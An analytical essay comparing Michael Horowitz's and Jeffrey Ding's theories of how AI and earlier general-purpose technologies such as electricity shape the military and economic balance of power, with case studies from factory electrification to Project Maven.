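# AI as a source of national power: Horowitz and Ding on innovation and diffusion

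## Technology and national power before the AI debate

States, above all the United States and China, compete over artificial intelligence (AI) because their governments expect it to add to their economic and military strength. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will become the ruler of the world. Much of the scholarly argument about this rivalry concerns whether a country that leads in AI will stay ahead or others will catch up. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz asks whether military uses of AI will spread to rival states and so narrow the gaps in power between them. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding asks which country will spread a new technology most thoroughly through its own economy and so pull ahead. Both political scientists compare AI to electricity rather than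 to a weapon, and both think that using a technology well matters more than inventing it.

### Growth and military power

The balance of power is the distribution of military and economic strength among states. Polarity is the number of states in the first rank. A unipolar system has one, a bipolar system two and a multipolar system several. Nineteenth-century Europe was multipolar, and Bismarck advised being one of three in a world of five great powers. The Cold War was bipolar, and after the Soviet collapse the United States was for a time the only state in the first rank. A lasting lead in AI could push the world back towards one dominant state, while quick imitation by other states would push it towards several.

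The best-known account of how technology changes this distribution is the historian Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). Inventions and better ways of organising work benefit some countries more than others, so some economies grow faster. Even a small difference in growth adds up. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 3% a year and the other at 2%, the first will be about 60% larger after fifty years. The faster-growing state can pay for bigger and better-equipped forces, and political influence follows, often decades later. Horowitz accepts the core of this argument, that no country keeps military superiority for long without an economy to support it.

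Some readers took Kennedy to be making a stronger claim. *Why the Superpowers Could Both Decline* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) summarized him as saying that economic and technological developments "determine" military power. That claim was a poor guide to forecasting. Kennedy expected Japan and China to rise, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Europe to decline. The political scientist Henry Nau, writing in the early 2000s, judged that only the forecast about Russia had held up, and blamed Kennedy's neglect of domestic institutions. Domestic reforms had revived American and European power, while delayed reforms had slowed Japan. China has since risen a great deal, so Nau's own verdict has held up only in part. His objection still has force, because growth only gives a state the means of power, and domestic politics affects both growth and how the state uses those means.

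### Leading sectors

Kennedy's chain begins with technology but leaves open which technologies matter and how long their benefits last. The international relations scholars Robert Gilpin, George Modelski and William Thompson offered an answer that became what Ding calls the "standard explanation" in his doctoral thesis, *The rise and fall of great technologies and powers* (2021).

According to the leading-sector account, a major breakthrough creates a new, fast-growing industry, the leading sector, such as cotton textiles in the late eighteenth century or steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth. One country dominates the industry early. With few competitors abroad, that country's firms earn monopoly profits, which lift growth at home and help pay for a navy or an army. Then foreigners learn to make the same goods, prices fall and the extra profits disappear. To stay on top, the leader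 has to be first again in the next industry.

Gilpin emphasized imitation. Followers can copy the leader's methods without repeating all the leader's mistakes, so a dominant state tends to lose its technical advantage over time. Modelski and Thompson covered a longer period in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), matching successive world leaders, including Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, with bursts of growth in new industries or trades.

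On this view, a technological lead is valuable but brief, and whoever innovates first gains the most. The idea has spread well beyond universities. A review of Ding's book by the IMF (2024) credits historians such as Kennedy with popularising it, and in the 1980s it led people to see Japan's strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors as the start of a change in world leadership. Ding objects that the technologies with the largest effects bring their benefits late and across many industries, rather than early and in one.

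### General-purpose technologies and the electric factory

Economists call technologies of this kind general-purpose technologies. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) draw three defining properties from the economic literature. A general-purpose technology has great potential for continual improvement. It is pervasive, meaning that many industries use it, for many different purposes. It also has strong complementarities with other technologies, so most of the benefit arrives only when people invent or redesign other things to go with it.

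All three conditions have to hold, which excludes many technologies. Screws don't qualify because, although almost every industry uses them, they only fasten things together. Aircraft improved for decades and worked well alongside other inventions, but Ding and Dafoe leave them out because aircraft propulsion has a limited range of uses. The boundary is fuzzy. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, noticed that published lists ran from the waterwheel to the laser, and worried that history might not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. Nobody seriously disputes that electricity qualifies, though, and its history in American factories is the standard evidence that the benefits of a general-purpose technology arrive slowly.

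Ding and Dafoe date the electric dynamo, the machine that turns motion into current, to 1871. Electric motors were probably driving factory machinery by 1883. In the table below, the share of power comes from the horsepower series in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*, and the two productivity indexes come from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983).

| Year | Electric motors' share of US manufacturing horsepower | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
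|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 4.5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 55% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 82% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electricity went from a curiosity to the main source of factory power. In that period output per hour rose by only 28%, and output per unit of capital fell by 30%. In the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72% and output per unit of capital by about half. David and Wright find the same break in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. In manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, as one would expect if nearly all of them shared the cause.

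The way steam-powered factories worked explains the delay. A single engine turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Every machine had to stand in a row parallel to a shaft, regardless of the order of the work. The whole system turned all day even if only a few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop the plant.

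The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later, engineers divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. Finally, they gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement they called unit drive, and removed the shafts. Managers could then place machines in the order of production, use overhead cranes, and stop one department without stopping the rest. Factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings, since the roof no longer had to carry the shafting.

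Fuel savings were a minor part of this, because energy for driving machines made up only 0.5% to 3% of total production costs by Devine's estimate. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as belts and shafts. By 1901 F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, was citing reports of 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

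Informed engineers knew what electricity could do some twenty years before its effects showed in the national figures, so ignorance cannot be the main explanation for the delay. David and Wright point instead to existing factories, which were still serviceable and which owners could not profitably scrap. Cheap power from large regional utilities arrived only after about 1914, and the investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms the chance to build new plants around unit drive.

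Evidence from individual factories supports much of this story. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, used state reports on manufacturers in North Carolina, where the share of textile mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Because better-run mills might have been more likely to electrify, Damron followed the same mills over time, and found that those that switched raised their output and productivity relative to those that did not. Mills that had invested in water power were slower to switch than mills with steam engines. Corporations electrified their factories faster than partnerships or individuals did, probably because they could raise capital more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant also helped, but only within about 30 kilometres.

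The growth-accounting studies that Damron cites attribute between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to electrification, and even a quarter is a large share for a single technology. Productivity also grew because employers responded to higher wages by reorganising work and hiring more carefully. The end of mass immigration from Europe had pushed up industrial wages, which were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices after 1920 than a decade earlier.

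### Adoption capacity

Armies and navies also have old equipment and settled habits, which Horowitz made the basis of a theory of military change. Adoption capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), holds that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to suit.

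The financial requirement depends on the cost of each unit of hardware and on whether the technology has a commercial market. Railways spread quickly in the nineteenth century because merchants wanted to ship goods, so no army could keep them to itself for long. Stealth technology is expensive, complex and useful only to militaries, and very few states have managed to copy it.

The organisational requirement is harder to see from outside. Horowitz asks whether an innovation disrupts what a force regards as its main task, and whether it threatens the force's highest-status members, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Older organisations tend to struggle more with such changes, particularly if they spend little on research and experimentation.

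An innovation's effect on the balance of power depends on how much it costs and how much it disrupts existing habits. An expensive innovation that suits existing habits favours states that are already rich and strong. If an innovation is cheap but very disruptive, a leading military may fail to adopt it while a newer rival succeeds, and Horowitz expects rankings to change in this way. When both cost and disruption are high, few states can follow, so the first to succeed has a long first-mover advantage, the benefit of having something that others cannot yet match. States that cannot adopt an innovation can counter it, form alliances or move towards neutrality, according to Horowitz's dissertation, also called *The diffusion of military power*.

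Horowitz's favourite example is the aircraft carrier. In August 1917 a British officer, Ernest Dunning, twice landed an aeroplane on the warship *Furious* by slipping sideways past its funnel and bridge, and drowned on the third attempt. The Admiralty needed a ship with an unobstructed deck, and by 1918 Britain had the technology. According to *How They Got Planes On Ship*, in Invention & Technology, the Admiralty converted the partly completed hull of an Italian ocean liner into HMS *Argus*, which had a clear flight deck from end to end.

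But the Royal Navy was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and its admirals had made their careers in them. They saw the carrier mainly as a way to launch spotter planes that would help battleships aim. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to the battleship and came to treat the carrier as a mobile airfield that could strike on its own. Horowitz considers this way of fighting, rather than the ship itself, the military innovation.

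Carrier operations proved difficult to copy even after everyone understood the idea. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018 China had worked on them for two decades and, in Horowitz's judgement, was only then becoming competent.

One weakness of the theory, which Horowitz concedes when discussing the related idea of an "open" military culture, is that it is hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt an innovation until it has tried. An analyst who knows that Britain misjudged the carrier can easily attribute this to the Royal Navy's attachment to battleships, but predicting the misjudgement in 1918 would have been harder. Analysts can at least observe budgets, promotion rules and an organisation's age beforehand, and the theory is most useful where it relies on them.

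### Two kinds of diffusion

Scholars use "diffusion" for two processes with different effects on power. Diffusion between states, from the country that first has a technology to other countries, tends to level power because it ends the leader's monopoly. Diffusion within a state, through its firms, sectors or military units, can widen gaps in power because countries with the same technology may differ greatly in how many of their organisations use it and how well.

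Horowitz gives the example of Prussia. In the middle of the nineteenth century, the countries of Europe all obtained railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move and direct large forces quickly, which gave it an advantage until other armies reorganised.

Electrification offers an economic parallel. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and David and Wright report that by the end of the 1930s British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. As a follower, Britain could adopt a mature system without repeating the pioneer's detours. But the United States had widened its already large lead over Britain in output per worker during the 1920s. British manufacturing productivity growth rose from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, still far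 below the American pace of the 1920s. American growth dropped to about 2% a year after 1929, so the lead grew rapidly for only about a decade. Similar growth rates in the two countries afterwards would have left much of the gap in place.

David and Wright suggest that schooling was part of the reason. American employers could hire large numbers of high-school graduates who were literate, numerate and quick to learn new routines, and American managers had long experience of using expensive labour profitably. In Britain, apprenticeships were in decline and no system of technical schooling had replaced them. It is uncertain how much of the difference this explains, since British manufacturers in the 1920s were also losing export markets and struggling with an overvalued pound.

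## Whether military AI spreads to rivals: Horowitz in 2018 and the reply

Adoption capacity theory explains how finished military innovations spread, so it did not quite fit AI in 2018, when no military had built a new way of fighting around the technology. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz judged that AI had not yet reached even the stage of the tank's first use in the First World War. He therefore asked what would make military AI easy or hard for rivals to copy, and described two scenarios with opposite effects on the balance of power.

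### AI as an enabler

Horowitz calls AI an "enabler" because, like electricity or the combustion engine, it goes into many other machines, whereas a missile or a submarine does one kind of job. He names three military uses: steering vehicles and drones without a human operator, interpreting information, and helping commanders coordinate a battle. Some of these differ little from civilian uses. The software of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video, does much the same work as software that tags holiday photographs.

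Horowitz limited his 2018 article to narrow AI, meaning systems that do one constrained task, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. He thought these would matter most to militaries over the following two decades, and gave artificial general intelligence only a few lines. The language models in military use by 2026 fall outside his definition of narrow AI because they can summarise documents, write code and answer questions about a battlefield. They also cost far more to train than a program that recognises trucks, which matters for his argument about cost.

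Horowitz drew three questions from adoption capacity theory. The first was how AI might change fighting, which depends partly on who has it. The machine gun helped attackers when only one side had it, but once both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War. Horowitz expected AI to speed up operations, and thought it might make large numbers of cheap, networked drones more useful than a few excellent aircraft. Modern militaries had been moving towards fewer and better machines since the Second World War.

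He then found that an organisation's ability to adopt AI depended on the use. Maven threatened nobody of high status and left the armed services organised as before. An air force run by fighter pilots would find drone swarms much harder to adopt, and battle-management software would require new specialities and new promotion paths.

Horowitz's remaining question was how fast AI would spread between states. AI is an awkward case for a theory in which hardware costs matter. A pilot flies the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, remotely. A version that flew itself would differ only in its software, which is easy to copy. But training an advanced algorithm takes a great deal of computing hardware, and running the finished one takes far less. A state that can get the finished algorithm avoids most of the expense, while a state that has to train its own may be unable to afford it.

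### Two scenarios

In Horowitz's first scenario, military AI depends on commercial AI. Companies in many countries can profit by copying each other, and some give their tools away, as Google did with its TensorFlow software in 2015. Firms in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore could lead or could match innovations soon after they appear. Rich countries with small populations or high labour costs, such as Australia and Israel, would have good reason to replace soldiers with machines. First-mover advantages would shrink. Competition would involve many countries and would resemble the late nineteenth-century contest in steel, chemicals and electricity more than the space race, which two governments ran for their own purposes. Militaries with tools of similar quality might then compete on quantity.

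In the second scenario, the most important military uses have no civilian counterpart, or most states cannot afford the computing. Few companies have reason to develop software that runs a battle at machine speed. Even image recognition needs extra protection when an enemy tries to hack or deceive it. Rivals would have to steal such systems or work out how to build them by observing them. The gains would stay with a few great powers, mainly the United States, China and Russia, though these could still overtake one another.

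Horowitz doesn't say how likely either scenario is, so events can hardly refute the article as a whole. Its most useful part is the set of conditions it attaches to each scenario, because anyone can check where military AI comes from and how much it costs.

The leading military can lose ground whether or not its technology is easy to copy. If everyone has similar technology, the advantage goes to whoever organises around it best. In 1940 Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft that could in theory support troops on the ground. Germany won the Battle of France, in Horowitz's account, because it had a new concept for using them together. If the technology is hard to copy, a leader that fails to use its own inventions may fall behind a rival that adopts them faster, and will struggle to catch up. Horowitz feared that this would happen to the United States, as it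 had to the Royal Navy with the aircraft carrier.

Horowitz's main evidence was the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on a carrier autonomously. The US Navy could have developed it into a stealthy armed aircraft but instead funded the MQ-25, a drone that refuels crewed fighters. He attributes this choice to bureaucratic resistance. The example is weaker than that of the British battleship admirals, because refuelling has an obvious military value and no war has yet shown the choice to be wrong.

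### One dynamo does not electrify a navy

Ding and Dafoe dispute the inference that AI's commercial origins will narrow the gap in power between leading militaries and their rivals. In *Engines of Power* (preprint 2021, journal version 2023), they argue that a military with a single dynamo has not adopted electricity in any meaningful sense. It also needs searchlights, radios, gun controls and people who can maintain them, and it has to get most of this from the civilian economy. A general-purpose technology therefore favours militaries with access to a strong civilian industry in that technology. If the leading military powers also have the strongest industries, the technology preserves their lead.

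Part of the disagreement is over the word "diffusion", which Horowitz uses for the spread of technology between states and Ding and Dafoe use for its spread within one. A state can obtain a technology quickly and still take decades to use it widely, so both sides could be right about the same country. Ding and Dafoe also acknowledge in a footnote that levelling is only one of Horowitz's scenarios, and that he allowed for military-only research and for computing costs that would exclude all but the wealthiest. Their objection applies only to the levelling scenario.

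To test their theory, they traced the military use of electricity from the mid-nineteenth century to the end of the First World War, using engineers' journals, officers' writings and the records of British men who appealed against conscription. They compared Britain with Russia, and electricity with the submarine, which entered navies in the same period but had few civilian uses. If Russia kept up in submarines but not in electricity, general poverty or a conservative military culture could not easily explain why it lagged in electricity.

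Many people at the time expected electricity to produce wonder weapons. In 1911 the magazine *Technical World* imagined a war in 1950 in which invisible currents blew up ammunition stores without warning. In practice, armed forces used electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio and the central control of naval guns, and electrified factories turned out more weapons of every kind. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who championed electrical equipment, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

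Adoption was slow, as the dates in Ding and Dafoe's preprint indicate:

| | Radio in navies | Radio in air forces | Electric firing of naval guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First introduced | 1900 (Britain) | 1916–18 | Early 1870s (Britain) |
| First used in war | 1904–05 | First World War, very ineffectively | 1914–18 |
| In widespread use | 1914 (Britain) | 1938 (Germany) | 1914 (half the British battle fleet) |

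Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, so even the Royal Navy took about a quarter of a century to use them widely. But the length of the delay depends on what one counts as the innovation. Ding and Dafoe also treat the electrically powered machine guns that the United States bought for the Vietnam War as a late case of the electric firing that British ships had in the 1870s, but it is doubtful that these are the same innovation.

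The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Horowitz's theory would predict this kind of resistance. Other evidence suggests that civilian industry also affected military adoption. The US Army paid its electrician-sergeants roughly $40 a month in the pre-war years, while civilians with similar skills could make about $100. The army's coastal forts used direct current while commercial utilities were moving to alternating current, until the expense of separate power systems led the army to switch too.

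### Britain, Russia and the submarine

Britain and Russia entered the First World War at opposite extremes in military communications. Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. The Russian military had tried hard to make up for this by sponsoring research, training scientists and subsidising manufacturers. It had excellent electric mines, and in 1904 it jammed Japanese radio, the first use of electronic warfare. But Russia imported its high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, and the war cut off the supply.

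At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, German forces captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers. One of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines, and the Germans could learn its marching orders because the Russians lacked the skills to encrypt them. Exhausted troops and poor coordination between commanders also contributed to the defeat.

Russia did better with submarines than with electricity. It had 18 before the war and in 1912 launched the first that could lay mines. In the Baltic, its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant ships in 1916–17, and British submarines there sank 15 in total. But the British boats in the Baltic were a small part of the Royal Navy's submarine force, so these figures understate Britain's lead. Submarines are also an imperfect contrast with electricity, because they ran on electric motors under water. Russia depended on Germany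 for engines and lost that source when the war began.

Russia was a leading power and had several electrical devices early, yet it failed to electrify its forces. This case refutes the idea that commercially driven technology always narrows military gaps, but, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge, it cannot show how often such failures occur.

The case also offers leading powers only limited reassurance. Germany was Britain's main challenger, and its factories adopted electric power at about the American rate. On Ding and Dafoe's reasoning, a challenger with an industry like Germany's could exploit electricity as well as the leader. Their evidence concerns tsarist Russia, a laggard with weak industry, and present-day China looks far more like imperial Germany.

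### Project Maven, 2017 to 2026

Maven, Horowitz's example in 2018, has since become a good public test of both arguments. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took its place. Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026) reports that the ceiling of Palantir's contract rose from $480 million in 2024 to $1.3 billion in May 2025. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every American combatant command was using the resulting platform, the Maven Smart System, by March 2026.

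*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the platform works. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar and other feeds on one map, marks possible targets and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike them. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using it performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people had in the Iraq war. In 2026 American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That figure measures the pace of the strikes, not whether the targets were the right ones.

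Maven's language functions have run on Claude, a general-purpose model that the AI company Anthropic sells commercially. Palantir brought Claude to classified networks under a partnership announced in November 2024. So the premise of Horowitz's first scenario holds. It is much less clear whether rivals can copy Maven. NATO allies use it, but with American consent. A rival with an equally good language model would still have to connect it to its own sensors and forces. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data in 2024. Even for the Pentagon, which already had the rest of the platform, adding another company's model to these classified systems takes a lot of work, according to its chief technology officer, Emil Michael. Much of Maven is thus as hard to copy as the technology in Horowitz's second scenario, even though one of its main components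 is on sale to the public.

Ding and Dafoe estimated that if AI followed electricity's timetable, its gestation could last until around the 2050s. That looks too slow, at least for intelligence and targeting. Maven reached every combatant command in nine years, and Claude went from classified networks to use in a war in less than two years. But intelligence and targeting are only part of what a military does, and CSIS cites an April 2025 government audit that found the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding its wider effort to connect sensors and commanders.

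Their argument about industry has held up better. The Pentagon could draw on Google, Palantir and Anthropic without building such companies itself, but it needed their cooperation. In 2026 Anthropic refused to permit "any lawful use" of Claude and kept its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Rozouvan and Barton (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that the Marine Corps then ruled it out for Maven. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to supply classified networks, so the United States has substitutes that a country with only one strong AI company would lack.

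### Downloading, training and withholding models

Rivals can obtain some models without anyone's consent. Several companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt the models. The Next Web (2026) reported one such release by a French company in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. This is very close to what Horowitz expected of finished algorithms.

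In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* (2020), Horowitz wrote that the relative cost of computing power was declining, which would make imitation easier. Each calculation has become cheaper, but developers now use so many more of them that the total cost of training a leading model has risen. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. Few countries can afford to keep up, but many can use a slightly older model as long as some developer with a large budget chooses to publish one.

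Developers can also hold a model back. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, estimated that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. Horowitz's first scenario does not include restricted release as a barrier, since he expected the profit motive to spread commercial advances.

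The barrier did not last long. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Only eight months earlier, Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. Both companies are American, so this is evidence of how briefly one firm can stay ahead, but only indirect evidence of how fast a foreign rival could follow.

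### Horowitz's later position

Horowitz's view has moved a little since 2018. In the pandemic essay, he turned the two scenarios into two kinds of use within the same military. Uses derived from commercial products would be more common and bring small first-mover advantages, while specialised uses, such as managing a complex battle, would be rarer and bring much larger ones. He added that even an easily copied technology could benefit some militaries more than others, which concedes a good deal to Ding and Dafoe. He put Maven in the commercial group, but it has since grown from labelling images into planning strikes, so the two groups are harder to separate than he supposed.

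In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) turns to whether AI makes nuclear war more likely. He argues that this depends mainly on how confident states are that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, because less confident states have more reason to automate dangerously. He does not return to the two scenarios, but still holds that leadership in technology is "less than half the battle" for military power.

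Horowitz has since added an account of how trust in a technology changes. Early users tend to rely on it too much and later ones too little, and with experience users' trust comes to match its performance. In 2018 he worried mostly that a leading military would fail to adopt AI. By 2026 he also worried that militaries might adopt it before they understood its limits.

He does not take this as a reason for delay. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a Texas National Security Review interview that year, he again called AI a general-purpose technology and said it could be in every military system within a decade. He said a model trained on the internet would not help detect a missile launch, because that takes specialised data. He also complained that the Pentagon had been slow to expand uses of AI that already worked. Maven was in every combatant command by then, so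 his complaint implies that most other proven uses had not spread nearly as far.

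## Ding's theory of economic leadership, 2024

The Pentagon has trouble spreading uses of AI that already work. For Ding, a larger version of this problem decides which country leads the world economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country pulls ahead if it spreads a general-purpose technology through its economy faster than its rivals do, even if someone elsewhere invented it. His article of the same year in International Studies Quarterly, *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*, focuses on how the United States overtook Britain before 1914.

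Ding wants to explain why productivity grows faster in some great powers than in others for decades at a time. He counts a country as a great power if its economy is both large and efficient, which excludes Switzerland because it is rich but small. In his reply to four reviews in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), a roundtable by Drezner, Wei and colleagues, he says that all the countries in his historical cases ranked in the world's top six on a measure combining size and efficiency.

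### Two routes to leadership

Ding sets his theory against the leading-sector account on four points:

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains arrive | Soon after the breakthrough, while foreigners cannot yet copy it | Decades later, after many industries have reorganised |
| Where the advantage lies | Monopoly profits from innovation in a new industry | Faster and wider use at home |
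| How widely growth is spread | A few fast-growing industries | Most of the economy |
| Which institutions help | Advanced research, star inventors, close ties with firms in key industries | Broad engineering training and common standards |

The two theories differ most over a country that dominates the new industries of its day but is slow to use their products in the rest of its economy. The first theory predicts that such a country will rise, while Ding's predicts that it will stall. Germany before 1914 and Japan in the 1980s are the main candidates for this case.

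Ding does not think every important technology works this way. In a podcast from the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), he said AI differs from electric vehicles and quantum technology because almost every sector could use it.

Ding proposes that the cause is skill infrastructure, the education, training and standards that give many engineers the skills a general-purpose technology requires. Somebody has to adapt such a technology to each industry, because a shipyard and a textile mill need different machines. Ordinary engineers do most of that work, so a country with a few brilliant inventors but a shortage of competent engineers will adapt the technology slowly.

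Ding points out in the China Leadership Monitor that training also spreads information. Engineers who learned the same methods and work to the same standards can tell a toolmaker what a bicycle factory needs and tell the factory's owner what the newest tools can do.

This mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't establish that skills matter more than other conditions for adoption. Damron's evidence from North Carolina suggests that access to capital also mattered, so differences in finance could explain some of the pattern that Ding attributes to skills.

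### Two countries and a delay

In a hypothetical example that is not from Ding, country A invents a technology and adopts it in another 2% of its economy each year, starting in year 0. Country B, whose economy is the same size, gets the technology in year 5 and adopts it in another 4% each year. B catches up in year 10, when both countries use the technology in 20% of their economies. By year 20, B uses it in 60% of its economy and A in 40%.

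If B instead gets access only in year 15, it catches up in year 30. When B catches up also depends on how much faster it adopts than A. If B adopted at 2.5% a year instead of 4%, it would not catch up until year 25, even with the original five-year delay.

B takes even longer to make up the output it has missed. Suppose that each country's extra output in a given year is proportional to the share of its economy using the technology. If B gets access in year 5, its total gains overtake A's in about year 17, seven years after it draws level in adoption. If B gets access in year 15, its total gains never overtake A's. B finishes adopting in year 40, but its lead ends when A finishes in year 50, which is too soon to make up for the late start.

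Access to a technology and the speed of its adoption therefore both matter. Ding's historical cases are mostly about speed, because the countries he compares could usually obtain one another's technology fairly soon.

### How the United States overtook Britain

In 1870 Britain was still the most productive of the large economies. By 1914 the United States had passed it in total output and in output per person. The new industries of the period included steel, chemicals, electrical equipment and, towards the end, cars.

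Germany dominated one of these new industries, synthetic dyes. An English chemistry student, William Perkin, made the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, but German companies working closely with university chemists made more than four-fifths of the world's supply by 1914. Germany gained on Britain economically, but the United States gained more, which would be surprising if dominance of a new industry decided economic rank.

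Ding credits interchangeable manufacture, a less glamorous technology. American factories used machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, to cut metal parts so accurately that workers could assemble them with little or no hand filing. The method developed in the federal armouries, which wanted muskets that soldiers could repair with spare parts. Makers of sewing machines, farm equipment, typewriters and bicycles then adopted it. A mechanic who had learned to cut rifle parts could use much of the same knowledge to cut parts for sewing machines.

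Britain had access to the method well before the United States moved ahead, since its government bought American machine tools for the rifle factory at Enfield in the 1850s. In the terms of the example above, Britain's problem was slow adoption. By 1907, according to Ding's article, American industry used more than twice as much machinery per worker as British or German industry.

That figure is good evidence that mechanisation had spread further in the United States, but weaker evidence about why. American wages were high and the country had plenty of land, coal and timber, so employers had strong reasons to replace workers with machines regardless of engineering education. A large home market for standard goods would also have encouraged them.

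Ding points to American engineering schools to show the part that skills played. The Morrill Act of 1862 gave the states federal land to fund colleges that taught agriculture and the "mechanic arts". The number of engineering schools rose from 6 around that time to 126 by the First World War. Engineers also agreed on standards. In 1864 the Philadelphia toolmaker William Sellers proposed a uniform screw thread that an ordinary machinist could cut. Railways and other large buyers gradually adopted it, which meant that a nut from one workshop would fit a bolt from another.

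Many of the new schools opened too late to have trained the engineers of the 1870s and 1880s. Growing industries also need engineers, which encourages colleges to train them. Education and mechanisation probably drove each other, and counting schools cannot separate the two effects.

Ding's evidence on the breadth of growth creates more problems for leading-sector theory. The industries associated with the period's "great inventions", such as electricity and chemicals, supplied only 29% of American productivity growth around the turn of the century. Still, 29% could be a large contribution if those industries made up, say, a tenth of the economy. Interchangeable manufacture also can't be credited with all of the other 71%, because some of it came from activities that had little to do with cutting metal.

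Germany's experience with chemistry supports Ding's distinction between research and use. Ding told The GW Hatchet that German universities dominated chemical research but did not combine it with engineering to create chemical engineering. American universities did, and their graduates learned about operations common to many kinds of industrial plants, such as distillation and filtering. But Ding's article dates the main effects of chemicals and electricity to after 1914, so chemical engineering can do much more to explain why the United States stayed ahead than why it took the lead.

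### Britain's rise and Japan's failed challenge

Britain's rise, between about 1780 and 1840, is harder to connect to a single technology. In his thesis, Ding considers iron, the steam engine and the factory system as possible general-purpose technologies, and cotton textiles as a possible leading sector. He gives most weight to iron, which was used in machinery for many industries, whereas the profits from cotton came from the textile industry alone.

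The timing supports Ding's theory, since productivity and industrial output began to rise steeply only decades after the famous textile inventions, such as the spinning jenny and the water frame. Ding also thinks that Britain was better than its rivals at producing mechanics who could build and maintain ordinary machinery. His examples include the mechanics' institutes, which gave evening lectures to working people. But most of these opened in the 1820s or later, so for the earlier decades he has to rely on apprenticeships and informal training.

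Japan's challenge to the United States is a more demanding test because the two theories predict different outcomes. Between 1960 and 1990, Japan's leading sectors grew faster than America's, and Japanese companies came to dominate consumer electronics and important kinds of semiconductors. Leading-sector theory therefore implied that Japan would overtake the United States. Instead, Japan stopped gaining on the United States in the 1990s, while American businesses widened their lead in using computers. Ding traces this lead to American universities, which had trained many more computer scientists and software engineers than Japanese universities had.

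David Kang, a reviewer in the Asia Policy roundtable, objects that Japan was never likely to catch up because its population was far too small. Ding replies that he measures power by economic size and efficiency rather than population, and that in the early 1990s Japan reached about 85% of American output per person and 71% of total American output.

Those two percentages must be based on different prices. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so at 85% of American output per person its economy would have been a little over 40% as large. The 71% reflects market exchange rates at a time when the yen was very strong. Kang therefore has the stronger argument about total size. But a small population does not explain why Japan stopped gaining in output *per person*, which is the question Ding's theory addresses.

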